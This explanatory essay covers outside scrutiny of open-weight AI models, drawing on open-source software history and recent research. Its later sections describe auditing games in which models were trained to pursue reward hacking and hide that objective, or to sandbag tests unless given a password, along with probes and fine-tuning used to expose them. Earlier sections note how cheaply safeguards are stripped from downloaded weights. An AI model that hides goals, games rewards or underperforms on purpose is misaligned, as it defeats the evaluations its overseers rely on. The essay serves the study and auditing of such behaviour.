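# Community oversight of open AI models: what outsiders can check, and what it takes

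## What is community oversight of an AI model?

Community oversight is the examination of an AI model, or of the data behind it, by people who need no one's approval and who aim to make flaws known and get them corrected. It depends on developers who publish their models for anyone to download, such as Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that releases its Olmo language models together with the text it trained them on. Because the Olmo 3 files were public, researchers at Arb Research, a research consultancy, and several universities could use them to test a common measure of progress, and publish the result, without asking permission. Developers usually show that a model has improved by giving its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) reports that the researchers showed that paraphrased copies of such questions in the training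 data can make progress look greater than it is, since a model that has trained on a reworded question may answer the original correctly without having become more capable.

Work like this can combine three activities. One is *inspecting*, which means reading the files a developer has published: data, code, licence, and the model card, the documentation page that accompanies a download. Inspecting can reveal a lot without running the model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team notes on the card for the company's largest open model that the download handles only text, while the version Alibaba runs as an online service also accepts images.

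*Interrogating* means working on the model itself. An examiner sends it questions, alters its internals, or records what goes on inside while it answers.

*Evaluating* means measuring a model against a stated standard, and the result depends a good deal on who chose the standard. When Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model in December 2026, it reported a score of 65.4 on an internal test of software tasks, ahead of 58.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports the reverse order on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, with 38 points for Ergo and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two tests measure different things, so both results may be right. But Amazon keeps its test private, so outsiders cannot rerun it, even with a complete copy of Ergo.

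Doing one of these activities well does not replace the others. Reading a dataset shows what went into a model, but not what the model learned from it. A model can also score well on a test and still fail badly on a question the test didn't include.

### Weights, training data and access

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into a prediction of the text that comes next. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as numerical parameters that a model learns during training and that let it map inputs to outputs. Training software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

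Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. The files contain numbers, and no line can be read as a fact or a rule.

Training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned its weights. An examiner would like to have both, because the weights reflect the data but don't contain a readable copy of it. CSET says only that access to training data may help explain a model's outputs. That caution is fair, because knowing that a model was trained on a million forum posts does not establish which of them, if any, produced a particular answer.

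Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Most people use it to adapt a model to their own work, but an examiner can also use it to test how much training it takes to undo a behaviour that the developer put in, which is often little. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that users can remove a model's safeguards at minimal cost once they have the weights. It also cites research in which well-meaning users weakened the safeguards by accident and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

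How much a tester can learn about a model depends on access. *Black-box access* lets the tester only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* lets the tester read and change the model's weights and its internal activity, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose a tester asks for help with a poison and gets a refusal. With black-box access, the tester learns that this wording drew a refusal this time, but cannot be sure whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. With white-box access, the tester can record which internal values shift when the model refuses, change them, and see whether the refusal disappears.

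Black-box testing can still reveal details a developer has not disclosed. In 2020, OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models only through an online interface, and outsiders worked out the sizes of the available versions by running standard tests through it.

### Degrees of release

That example comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), a paper written at Hugging Face, which runs the website where developers typically publish open models. Solaiman sorted releases into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. The levels differ in what an outsider can do, except for staged release, which concerns timing. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months.

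| Release | Inspecting | Interrogating | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer chooses to announce | None | None |
| Hosted service | Published documents | Questions typed into a website or app | Possible, but slow and small in scale |
| API | Published documents | Automated questions; sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's terms | At scale, on whichever version the developer is serving |
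| Open weights | Also the weights, configuration files and licence | White-box access and unrestricted technical means to fine-tune | Repeatable on a fixed copy |
| Fully open | Also training data, code and intermediate versions | Also tracing behaviour to training examples and comparing stages of training | Also checking whether the test questions were in the training data |

The biggest difference in the table is between using a model through an API and downloading it. A developer who provides a model through an API can watch what testers do, limit their queries, withdraw their access, or replace the model overnight. Some developers of closed models give selected outsiders deeper access, but on the developer's terms. An outsider who has the weights has a copy that the developer cannot change, so a second tester can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model a year later. Solaiman notes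 that each step towards openness helps audits and community research but also makes it harder for the developer to control misuse.

A download is also less useful to people without the machines to run it. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes, and KIberblick reports that it needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type.

A fully open model lets outsiders investigate questions that open weights alone do not. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that people who download weights can run a model on their own machines and keep their data to themselves, but cannot see how the developer built it or what material went into it. "That's not an open model," he says. "That's open distribution." In his view, being able to run a model doesn't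 settle whether people can trust it or improve on it.

Landay's standard for a properly open model comes from the Model Openness Framework, a scheme of the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Linux and much other shared software. The framework grades a release by which of the model's components the developer publishes. According to Stanford HAI, the top class, "Open Science", requires code, tooling and either the training data or a thoroughly documented, auditable account of it. An examiner who has only the account cannot search the data for a home address or a copied exam question, which limits oversight. A fully open model in the strict sense comes with the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of the model that the developer saved during training.

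Landay is right that without the training data, nobody can study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions. But he goes too far in suggesting that anyone without the data can only observe a finished system from the outside and guess. An examiner with white-box access can run experiments by changing a value inside the model and watching how its behaviour changes. Landay also has a stake in the matter, since he thinks universities such as his own should be the ones to build fully open models.

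### Where current models stand

Most models that people call open are open-weight models by that test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that most providers of open weights do not fully reveal their training data. The largest releases of the second half of the year also fit the description.

Along with Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot has published a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run the model efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, puts the weights and the code repository under the company's own licence and offers no training data.

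Alibaba's model is harder for outsiders to check. The company published the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in August 2026, and sells a service called Qwen3.8-Max that it bases on the same model. The service accepts images, has built-in tools and can answer without first writing out its reasoning, whereas the download always reasons first. Yet the download's model card lists its scores under the service's name. An outsider whose copy scores lower may not be able to tell whether Alibaba overstated its result or measured a different configuration. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a launch report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Licences also vary within the model family. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* notes that the smaller 27-billion-parameter model has a standard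 licence that lets developers use, modify and redistribute it commercially.

The French company Mistral moved its Large 4 model from one row of the table to another within a month. It opened a preview through an API on 6 October 2026 and released weights on 29 October. The released weights were those of a different model, because Mistral had continued training for three weeks after the preview, raising the score on one test of coding in a terminal from 28% to 41%. Anyone who had found a flaw in the preview would have had to check whether the released model still had it. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists the weights and a compressed version among the released files, with a detailed technical report still to come. Mistral also assures customers that the model has a clear lineage from inception to release, but outsiders cannot verify this without training records.

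Amazon describes Ergo as "fully open-weights", which means much less than "fully open". According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), the licence lets users run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model free of charge, subject to conditions and a use policy. KIberblick reports that these conditions forbid users to deliberately bypass the model's safeguards or to use Ergo to reconstruct its training data. The second ban would make little sense if Amazon had published the data. Read literally, the terms rule out two ordinary ways of examining a model, which are breaking its safeguards to test how strong they are and extracting memorised passages to learn what it was trained on.

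Such terms are hard to enforce. Versions of Ergo without the safeguards were on Hugging Face a day after the release, and Özcan and colleagues consider technical access to weights more pressing than legal limits on their use. The ban will probably deter a university with a legal department more than an anonymous uploader.

Olmo is in the bottom row. Ai2 publishes its training data, code, checkpoints and evaluations, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* says that users can trace the model back to that data. Ai2's most recent fully open release, from 30 November 2026, is a set of five models that its *Introducing Olmicro* describes as suited to research on modest computing power. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. So the models that outsiders can examine most completely are currently much smaller than the biggest ones, and a result about a small Olmo model is only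 indirect evidence about a model the size of Kimi K3.

### From scrutiny to oversight

Inspecting, interrogating and evaluating a model are forms of scrutiny, but scrutiny alone doesn't change the model. Oversight requires four steps, and the work can stall at any of them: someone finds a flaw, someone else confirms it, a report reaches a person able to act, and that person corrects the copies that people use.

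Openness helps most with finding and confirming problems. It lets more people examine more of the model. Confirmation matters because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Alibaba, for example, recommends running its downloadable model at a setting that adds randomness to the choice of each word, so one bad answer may be a fluke. A second examiner with the same weights can repeat the test many times and count how often the bad answer recurs. Someone who repeats the test on a hosted service may be testing a model that the developer has since changed.

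Reporting a flaw is difficult because it is often unclear who should receive the report. In the case of the paraphrased benchmark questions, Ai2 could remove such text from its next dataset, the benchmark's creators could write new questions, and any other developer that trains on similar material has reason to check its own. A published paper may reach all of these people or none of them. When a flaw harms a user, someone must first trace the harm to a particular system, which Solaiman notes may be hard.

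Open models are harder to correct than hosted ones. When the developer of a hosted service changes the model it runs, every user gets the new version. People can copy and pass on downloaded weights indefinitely, as Özcan and colleagues stress, and the developer cannot recall them. A corrected release repairs only the copies whose owners replace them, and models already fine-tuned from the flawed version keep any flaws they inherited. Alibaba alone has released more than 460 models in the Qwen family, by the company's count in eWeek, not including versions made by outsiders.

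Outsiders developed a remedy in a case that Ai2 described in September 2026. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used Ai2's published data and code from the later stages of training to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. It then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from that training. Ai2 or someone else who maintains a version of the model still has to train and release a corrected one, and people running the old one have to switch, before the fix reaches users.

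## Why should many examiners find what a developer missed?

The case for community oversight rests on the claim that outsiders will find flaws the developer's own testers missed. The argument is that a developer's staff share an employer, a set of tools and a view of what the model is for, while publishing the model lets far more people examine it, with different skills and interests that lead them to test different things. A nurse might ask about drug doses, and a Welsh speaker might test it in Welsh. Outsiders should also have less reason to keep quiet about an awkward finding, because they owe the developer nothing.

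The easiest point to accept is that outside examiners owe the developer nothing. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, warn that developers who pick their own auditors may favour those less likely to expose embarrassing failures. The rest of the argument is less certain, because people who are allowed to examine a model may not do so, and those who all examine it in the same way may find little more than one of them would.

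### Linus's law

The argument comes from open-source software, whose source code (the instructions that programmers write) anyone may read and change. The programmer Eric Raymond made it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, published as a book in 1999. His chapter *Release Early, Release Often* describes how Linus Torvalds, in the early development of the Linux operating system, sometimes released more than one new version a day and treated his users as fellow developers. Raymond concluded that with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". He shortened this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's law.

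Raymond used "shallow" to mean easy for the person who happens to meet the bug. Adding testers raises the chance that somebody's tools and habits suit it. The testers also select themselves, and a person who has used a program, learned how it works and attempted a repair probably has something useful to offer. They need to talk only to a coordinator, not to each other, so adding people creates little extra work for the project. Torvalds added a correction that matters for oversight, which is that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and he thought finding it was the harder part.

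Raymond's main evidence for Linus's law was that Linux worked. He argued that if the law were false, a system that complex, with that many contributors, should have collapsed. This is weak evidence, because Linux also had an unusually able leader who decided which contributions to accept.

Robert Glass listed the law among the fallacies in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003). He objected that nobody had shown it to be true, and that research on code review suggested only the first two to four reviewers add much. Adam Petersen stresses in a review of the book that Glass was pointing out the lack of evidence for the claim, not saying that open source was worse than the alternative.

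Glass's objection draws on studies like *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997). Over 18 months, Porter, Siy and colleagues followed 88 inspections of new code at the telecoms company Lucent Technologies, randomly assigning one, two or four reviewers to each team. Pairs found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs.

The code had not run out of defects, because in the typical inspection no defect appeared on more than one reviewer's list. Porter and colleagues suspected the meetings where each team agreed on its final list, since larger teams rejected more of the reported problems, possibly including real ones. Meetings can't be the whole explanation, though, because two pairs that met separately also found no more than one pair. Only 13 of the inspections used a team of four, so the experiment could have missed a modest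 gain.

These reviewers were colleagues reading the same code under similar instructions, while Raymond was writing about users who run a program in thousands of different ways. A limit on the size of a review meeting is therefore weak evidence of how many users it takes to hit an unusual failure.

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, come closer to Raymond's crowd. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 of them in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. The number of flaws found rose faster than the number of researchers taking part, while each researcher could expect to find only a limited number in any one programme. In their model, each find reduces the chance of another by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.8, for example, a researcher would make four more finds on average after the first. Organisations that want to find more flaws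 therefore need new researchers as well as more effort from existing ones.

This is the best evidence here for Linus's law, but it doesn't prove that extra researchers caused the extra finds, because a programme with many flaws will attract more researchers. Maillart and colleagues also found that discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a programme in its 32nd week produced about a quarter as many as in its first. Researchers had left for newer programmes, even though later finds paid more on average.

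### Heartbleed and the free-rider problem

OpenSSL is free software that millions of websites used to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 the public learned of a flaw in it called Heartbleed. A visitor's computer periodically sends the website's server a "heartbeat" message to check that the connection is still open. Digital Trends explained that an attacker could send a fake heartbeat to make the server return data from its memory, including passwords and credit card numbers.

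The faulty code had been public for two years. Its author had co-written the technical standard for heartbeats, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed the code before accepting it. Large companies and government agencies relied on it, and academics had published papers on OpenSSL's security. None of them reported the flaw before Google and, shortly afterwards, the security firm Codenomicon found it.

Very few people were paid to inspect OpenSSL's code. Steve Marquess, president of the OpenSSL foundation, told LinuxInsider that it received less than $2,000 in donations in a typical year and that the developers were mostly volunteers with day jobs. The programmers' magazine acmqueue calculated that this money would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, while OpenSSL had more than half a million lines of code. The inspections at Lucent took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines.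 At that rate, reading all of OpenSSL once would take 11,000 hours, which would require 550 years of donations.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation also earned money from support contracts and consulting. But those contracts mostly paid for features particular customers wanted, and hardly ever for reviewing existing code.

Economists call this a free-rider problem. Everyone who uses a shared good benefits from its upkeep, whoever pays, so each user has a reason to let someone else pay. A bank that paid for a thorough review of OpenSSL would also have protected its competitors. Donations rose after Heartbleed, but eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* put the early total at only $9,000. Marquess thought the companies and governments using the software should pay for its upkeep.

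Skilled reviewers were scarce, as was money. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* points out that understanding someone else's code is harder than writing your own, and that only a tiny fraction of programmers have the security background to audit it. *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code*, an opensource.com article, blames the assumption that reviewers will turn up by themselves. That assumption may have been reasonable when there were few open-source projects, but there are now far too many for each to attract reviewers.

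Too few people examined OpenSSL's code, as a defender of Linus's law can point out. But if every surviving flaw is taken as proof that too few people looked, no counterexample to the law is possible. The law is useful only with an estimate of how many people actually examined the code, rather than how many could have.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Ten years later, one person caught a deliberate flaw in XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools found on many Linux systems. Andres Freund (2024) reported it to a public security mailing list on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He wrote that the two newest versions contained a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that seemed likely to give an attacker access to affected machines. Freund is a software developer and wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher".

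He had noticed that remote logins to his test systems were using too much processing power. A login attempt that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to the compression library, compared how the program ran with the backdoor active and inactive, and found code that intercepted a step in checking a user's login key.

Reading the public source code would probably not have revealed the backdoor. The attacker had put one part only in the packaged release files, not in the code repository where a reviewer would normally look, and had scrambled most of the rest and hidden it in two files that looked like test data, though no test used them. The code also checked for some of the debugging tools an investigator would use, and stayed inactive when it found them.

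This case supports both sides of the argument. Freund, an outsider with no duty to the project, found what its maintainers had let through, and he could trace the problem because the software was open to him. Others then helped work out what the code did, as he acknowledged later that day, which fits Torvalds's remark that one person finds a problem and another understands it. Most Linux distributions had not yet put the affected versions into their stable releases. But the discovery depended on one person being curious about a half-second delay. A less clumsy backdoor might have caused no delay, and nobody can count how many like that exist.

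### What many examiners are worth

Suppose each examiner has a probability *p* of finding a certain flaw in a model. If *n* examiners work independently, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With invented values of 1% for *p* and 300 for *n*, that is about 95%, although any single examiner would almost certainly miss the flaw. The size of a crowd can still mislead, because this calculation assumes that the examiners work independently.

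| Assumption about the 300 examiners | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| All work independently, each with a 1% chance | 95% |
| Only 10 have the tool that the flaw requires | 10% |
| Each expects the others to look, makes less effort and has a 0.1% chance | 26% |
| All run the same automated test, which has a 1% chance of detecting the flaw | 1% |

If finding the flaw requires a tool that only ten of 300 examiners have, the other 290 add nothing. Skill matters too, since one specialist with a 50% chance of finding the flaw is as useful as a group of 69 people with a 1% chance each.

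People look less carefully when they believe someone else has already looked. In the table, 300 people who each make a tenth of the effort do no better than 30 who look properly. OpenSSL's reputation may have had this effect, because a company could reasonably assume that such widely used software had been carefully reviewed many times.

The formula applies only if one examiner's failure has no bearing on whether the next will fail, so it doesn't apply when examiners share methods. If all 300 run the same test and it can't detect the flaw, they will all miss it, and so would another thousand running that test.

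Linux itself now has this problem. Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.1-rc4*, complained in May that AI-written reports had made the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable, with "different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the project's new documentation notes that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Because the list was private, they couldn't see that someone else had already reported the same bug. The project now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. At Lucent in the 1990s, two reviewers of the same code seldom found the same defect, but a hundred reports produced with AI tools may find no more than a single review would.

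Duplication can also create false confidence. Comparing two examiners' lists is one way to estimate how many flaws remain. If each finds 20 flaws and 10 are on both lists, the usual estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40 in total. If 18 are on both, the estimate drops to about 22, which suggests that hardly any remain, since the two have already found 22 between them. But two people using the same tool will have nearly identical lists however many flaws the tool can't detect. Porter and colleagues considered a method of this kind and rejected it for the opposite reason, that their reviewers' lists often had nothing in common.

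### Where AI models differ from software

Programmers write source code so that other programmers can read it. Someone who suspected a problem with OpenSSL's heartbeats could find the relevant lines and see that they never checked a message's stated length against its actual length. A model's weights can't be read that way, and neither could the files in which the XZ attacker hid code. An examiner of a model therefore has to work more like Freund, who noticed odd behaviour first and then looked for the cause.

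Flaws are also usually harder to fix in models than in software. According to Seger and colleagues, a software patch is usually fairly easy to make, resolves the problem completely and reaches users through automatic updates. A flaw in a model can rarely be patched this way. The developer may not be able to tell what causes it. If the cause is a bias in the training data, removing all of it may be impossible, and because a model's answers vary, further training may make a bad answer rarer without ruling it out. Downloaded copies also don't update themselves. Raymond's promise that the fix would be "obvious to someone" may therefore not hold for models, and neither may Torvalds's view that finding the problem is the harder part.

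Seger and colleagues divide the flaws of AI systems into two classes. *Discrete bugs* are self-contained faults such as an interface glitch, a data leak or a weakness in the login system. More examiners help to find them, but a developer can usually fix them cheaply and can pay outsiders to report them without publishing the model. *Complex safety challenges* are behaviours that appear unpredictably and that developers do not understand well. A model may have an ability that nobody notices until a user phrases a request in a new way or connects the model to other software, sometimes months after release.

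They judge openness most useful for complex safety challenges and less useful for discrete bugs. Nobody knows in advance what a complex problem will look like, so it helps to have many people trying different approaches. Some behaviours also appear only after someone modifies the model, so examiners need to be able to fine-tune it to find them. This view almost reverses the usual lesson from software, where the standard example of what openness catches is a discrete bug. It also means openness helps most with finding the flaws that are hardest to fix.

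Some evidence from AI suggests that a crowd adds less without deeper access. Seger and colleagues describe an early trial in which OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes to people who reported safety problems in ChatGPT. The entrants, who had only black-box access, sent in more than 1,500 submissions, but OpenAI noted few discoveries beyond what its own testers had found. The trial doesn't show whether this was because the entrants had limited access or because they all tried much the same tricks.

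The access that lets a researcher draw out a dangerous ability in a published model also lets an attacker do so. Seger and colleagues expect this risk to outweigh the benefits of publishing some highly capable models.

### Seeing and understanding

A deeper objection is that people can have access to a system without understanding it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the idea, which they trace to the Enlightenment, that observing a system produces insight, and that insight produces the knowledge needed to govern it. They list ten ways this can fail. For example, publishing too much material can make the important parts hard to find, and a system may change after someone has observed it. Openness also leaves individuals to find and interpret information, and they may not have the time or training to do so.

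One of Ananny and Crawford's examples is Google's photo app, which in 2015 labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google's engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say precisely where the fault lay, so an outsider who downloads a model's weights has no reason to expect an explanation either. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the whole system of people, institutions and software around an algorithm than look inside the algorithm itself. They add that exposure changes little when those responsible can safely ignore it. *Transparent to whom* (2018) makes the related argument that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience able to judge what it sees.

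Publishing a model is therefore not enough to make its developer accountable, but outside examination can still be useful. Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing a system's inner workings can provide insight and prompt further investigation. An examiner can help even with a very incomplete understanding of the system. When Freund sent his warning, he had not worked out what the backdoor checked before letting someone in, and he wrote that he did not understand why it took one of its steps. But he knew enough to tell people to update their machines. Google learned of the labels from a user who had seen them on his own photographs and could tell they were wrong without knowing how the app worked.

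Independent examiners are valuable because people can easily misread the behaviour of a model they only partly understand. A developer's team may keep misreading its own test results because everyone on it shares the assumption behind the mistake. An outsider who has no stake in the answer and tests the same behaviour by a different method can expose the error, even if they can't explain the model any better than the developer can.

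However, someone who only partly understands a flaw is better able to warn others about it than to fix it. People with the compromised version of XZ Utils could go back to an older one without the backdoor. Users of a model with a flaw that nobody can explain may not have that option, because the older model may have the same flaw.

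## What can outsiders learn from public weights?

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can ask it the same question a thousand times, retrain it, record its internal activity, and subtract its weights from those of another model. Repeated questions show how often the model behaves in a certain way, and retraining shows what others could make it do. Recording activity and comparing weights are ways to look for the causes of behaviour, so in principle they can reveal a flaw that no test question has triggered yet. In experiments so far, however, examining a model's internals has not consistently worked better than good questioning.

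### Repeated tests on a fixed copy

Because a language model's answers vary, one test run can mislead. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *When No Benchmark Exists*. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one model plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model grades the conversation. The result is a safety score from 0 to 100. On eight Norwegian scenarios, a single run of a model with its normal safety training typically scored 8.3 points away from the ten-run result, so a five-point difference between two models means little after one run each. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, though this slightly understates the error because the nine runs were among the ten.

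Local copies also let the researchers check the tool itself by running it on ordinary models and on copies altered to no longer refuse requests. Nobody outside the company can make such copies of a closed model. With a capable questioner and grader, the ordinary version nearly always scored higher than the altered one.

Outsiders need more than the same weights to repeat a test, because the model that asks the questions and the model that grades the answers also affect the score. Gautam and colleagues found that the smallest grader they tried rated as minor or harmless 44% of the failures that their strongest grader rated as serious. Two outsiders with identical copies can therefore get different results unless they also use the same questions, questioner and grader.

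### Why a single safety score misleads

Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, used local copies of five open-weight models to test whether a model that refuses one kind of harmful request also refuses others. The models came from Google, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek and had 12 to 70 billion weights. Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios for each of seven subjects, each in two forms. One form asked the model to identify a harm and recommend protections, and the other asked for help in committing it. Each model answered each form three times, for a total of 600 replies per subject and 4,200 in all.

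A language model graded the replies on five-point scales. Bugaud counted a reply as compliance if it gave harmful guidance in response to a request for help and that guidance scored at least three.

| Subject | Requests for help that got harmful guidance | Cases where a model recognised the harm but still helped |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
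| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The differences between types of request within a single model were just as large. Mistral Nemo helped with every surveillance request but with only 26.7% of those about trafficking. Llama 3.3, the most cautious of the five, never helped with environmental crime, yet it helped with 51.7% of the surveillance requests. In most of the surveillance cases, the model had correctly described the harm when asked to, so ignorance of the harm doesn't explain why it helped.

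Bugaud then calculated how much of the variation each factor accounted for. The subject explained 36%, the scenario within a subject 26%, and the model only 15%. The rest came from particular pairings of model and scenario. Among these models, the subject of a harmful request is therefore a better predictor of compliance than which model receives it.

A single safety score therefore depends heavily on which questions the tester included. These models would comply with about 22% of harmful requests in a test that drew equally on the first four subjects in the table, but 78% in a test on scientific fraud and surveillance. A developer could publish either number without falsifying anything. Google's Gemma 3 complied with 44% of requests on average, but that average would badly mislead a police force, because the model complied with 93% of requests about surveillance. It would also badly mislead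 a charity working against trafficking, a subject on which the model complied with only 8%.

Scores for each subject are better, though they still hide differences within a subject. On labour exploitation, for example, the models never helped to exploit migrants but complied with 84.4% of requests about monitoring workers.

A buyer can still learn something from a single score when two models are far apart. The five models ranked in a similar order on most subjects, and average compliance ranged from 16% for Llama 3.3 to 57% for Mistral Nemo. The order can change when models have closer scores. When Gautam and colleagues compared two models for a Norwegian public-sector buyer, the safer one depended on the category of scenario and on whether they looked at the average score or the share of very severe failures.

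Bugaud's exact percentages warrant caution. Bugaud chose the seven subjects to range from harms with their own criminal statutes and enforcement agencies to harms with neither, and the models complied most often on harms with neither. Seven kinds of violent crime would probably have produced a smaller spread in compliance. The main grader was Gemma 3, one of the models under test, and no human checked the grades. A second model agreed with it on about 95% of a sample, but the two may make the same mistakes. Bugaud also tested compressed versions of the models and used only one wording for each request.

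Other researchers can download the same five models, but they would have to write their own prompts. Bugaud has kept the original prompts and the replies private, because publishing them would give people a tested list of ways to get harmful help.

Bugaud repeated the test on five closed models through GitHub's Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. Scientific fraud and surveillance again had the highest average compliance, but at far lower rates of 16% and 9%. The closed models may be safer, or Copilot's own instructions and filters may have stopped some of the requests. Outsiders with only black-box access cannot tell which.

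### Retraining a model and reading its activity

Tests on a fixed copy show how the model behaves as published. Anyone can retrain open weights, so examiners also need to know what the model could become. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss model in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could do great damage. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, the retrained version might slightly increase what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

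Outsiders can now run the same kind of experiment on the published weights. Success is strong evidence because the retrained model can be shown to have the ability, while failure is much weaker evidence because it shows only that this team's training was not enough. OpenAI's "worst case" is therefore the worst that its own team achieved in 2025, and the weights will still be available to people with better training methods.

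When training gets a model to perform a task, outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. The amount of training is a clue. A model that can solve hard chemistry problems after training on one example almost certainly had the ability already, but after 10,000 examples nobody can be sure.

Outsiders can read a model's activity without retraining it. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a formula that uses the model's internal values to estimate whether some property is present. To build one for dishonesty, an examiner records those values while the model gives answers known to be honest or dishonest, then finds the weighted sum, *w* · *h* + *b*, that best separates the two groups. *h* is the list of internal values, *w* holds the weight given to each, and *b* shifts the dividing line. A high score on a new answer suggests dishonesty.

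A probe can show that a model's internal activity differs between two kinds of case, such as honest and dishonest examples, but the difference may not be the one the examiner meant to detect. If the dishonest examples were longer, the probe may have learned to detect length. Changing the internal values, which researchers call steering, is a better test of cause.

### Looking for behaviour that someone has hidden

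The hardest test of these methods is a model whose maker has tried to conceal something. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group tries to find the flaw without being told what it is. In one such game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it in training, which is called reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

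That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of a team's access from the effect of its skill. A game run at the UK's AI Security Institute does this better, because the same team examined the same models twice and had more access the second time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes this search for models that sandbag, or conceal their abilities during tests. One team trained five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd habits, such as using double negatives, which the team had added to cause false alarms.

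The examining team first had 160 person-hours to question the models and probe their activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, because it accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In a further 80 hours, when it could also fine-tune the models, it got two right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also flagged the double negatives. Fine-tuning worked much better. A single worked example of a test question, with its correct answer, restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. However, the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

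For many purposes, an examiner doesn't need proof that a model is underperforming on purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack can train it on one or more examples, test it before and after, and use the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this, and outsiders with the weights can do it too. Their evidence comes from one team's tests on models that people had deliberately trained to underperform. The method might work less well on a model that hides its abilities without having been deliberately trained to.

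Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a repeatable test, which is impossible with human teams once they know the answer. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was correct.

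The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tools changed how it questioned the model and had a helper model write many varied prompts. One tool gave the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat formatting, and raised success to 58.0%. A second had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), and a third supplied the opening words of the reply (51.6%).

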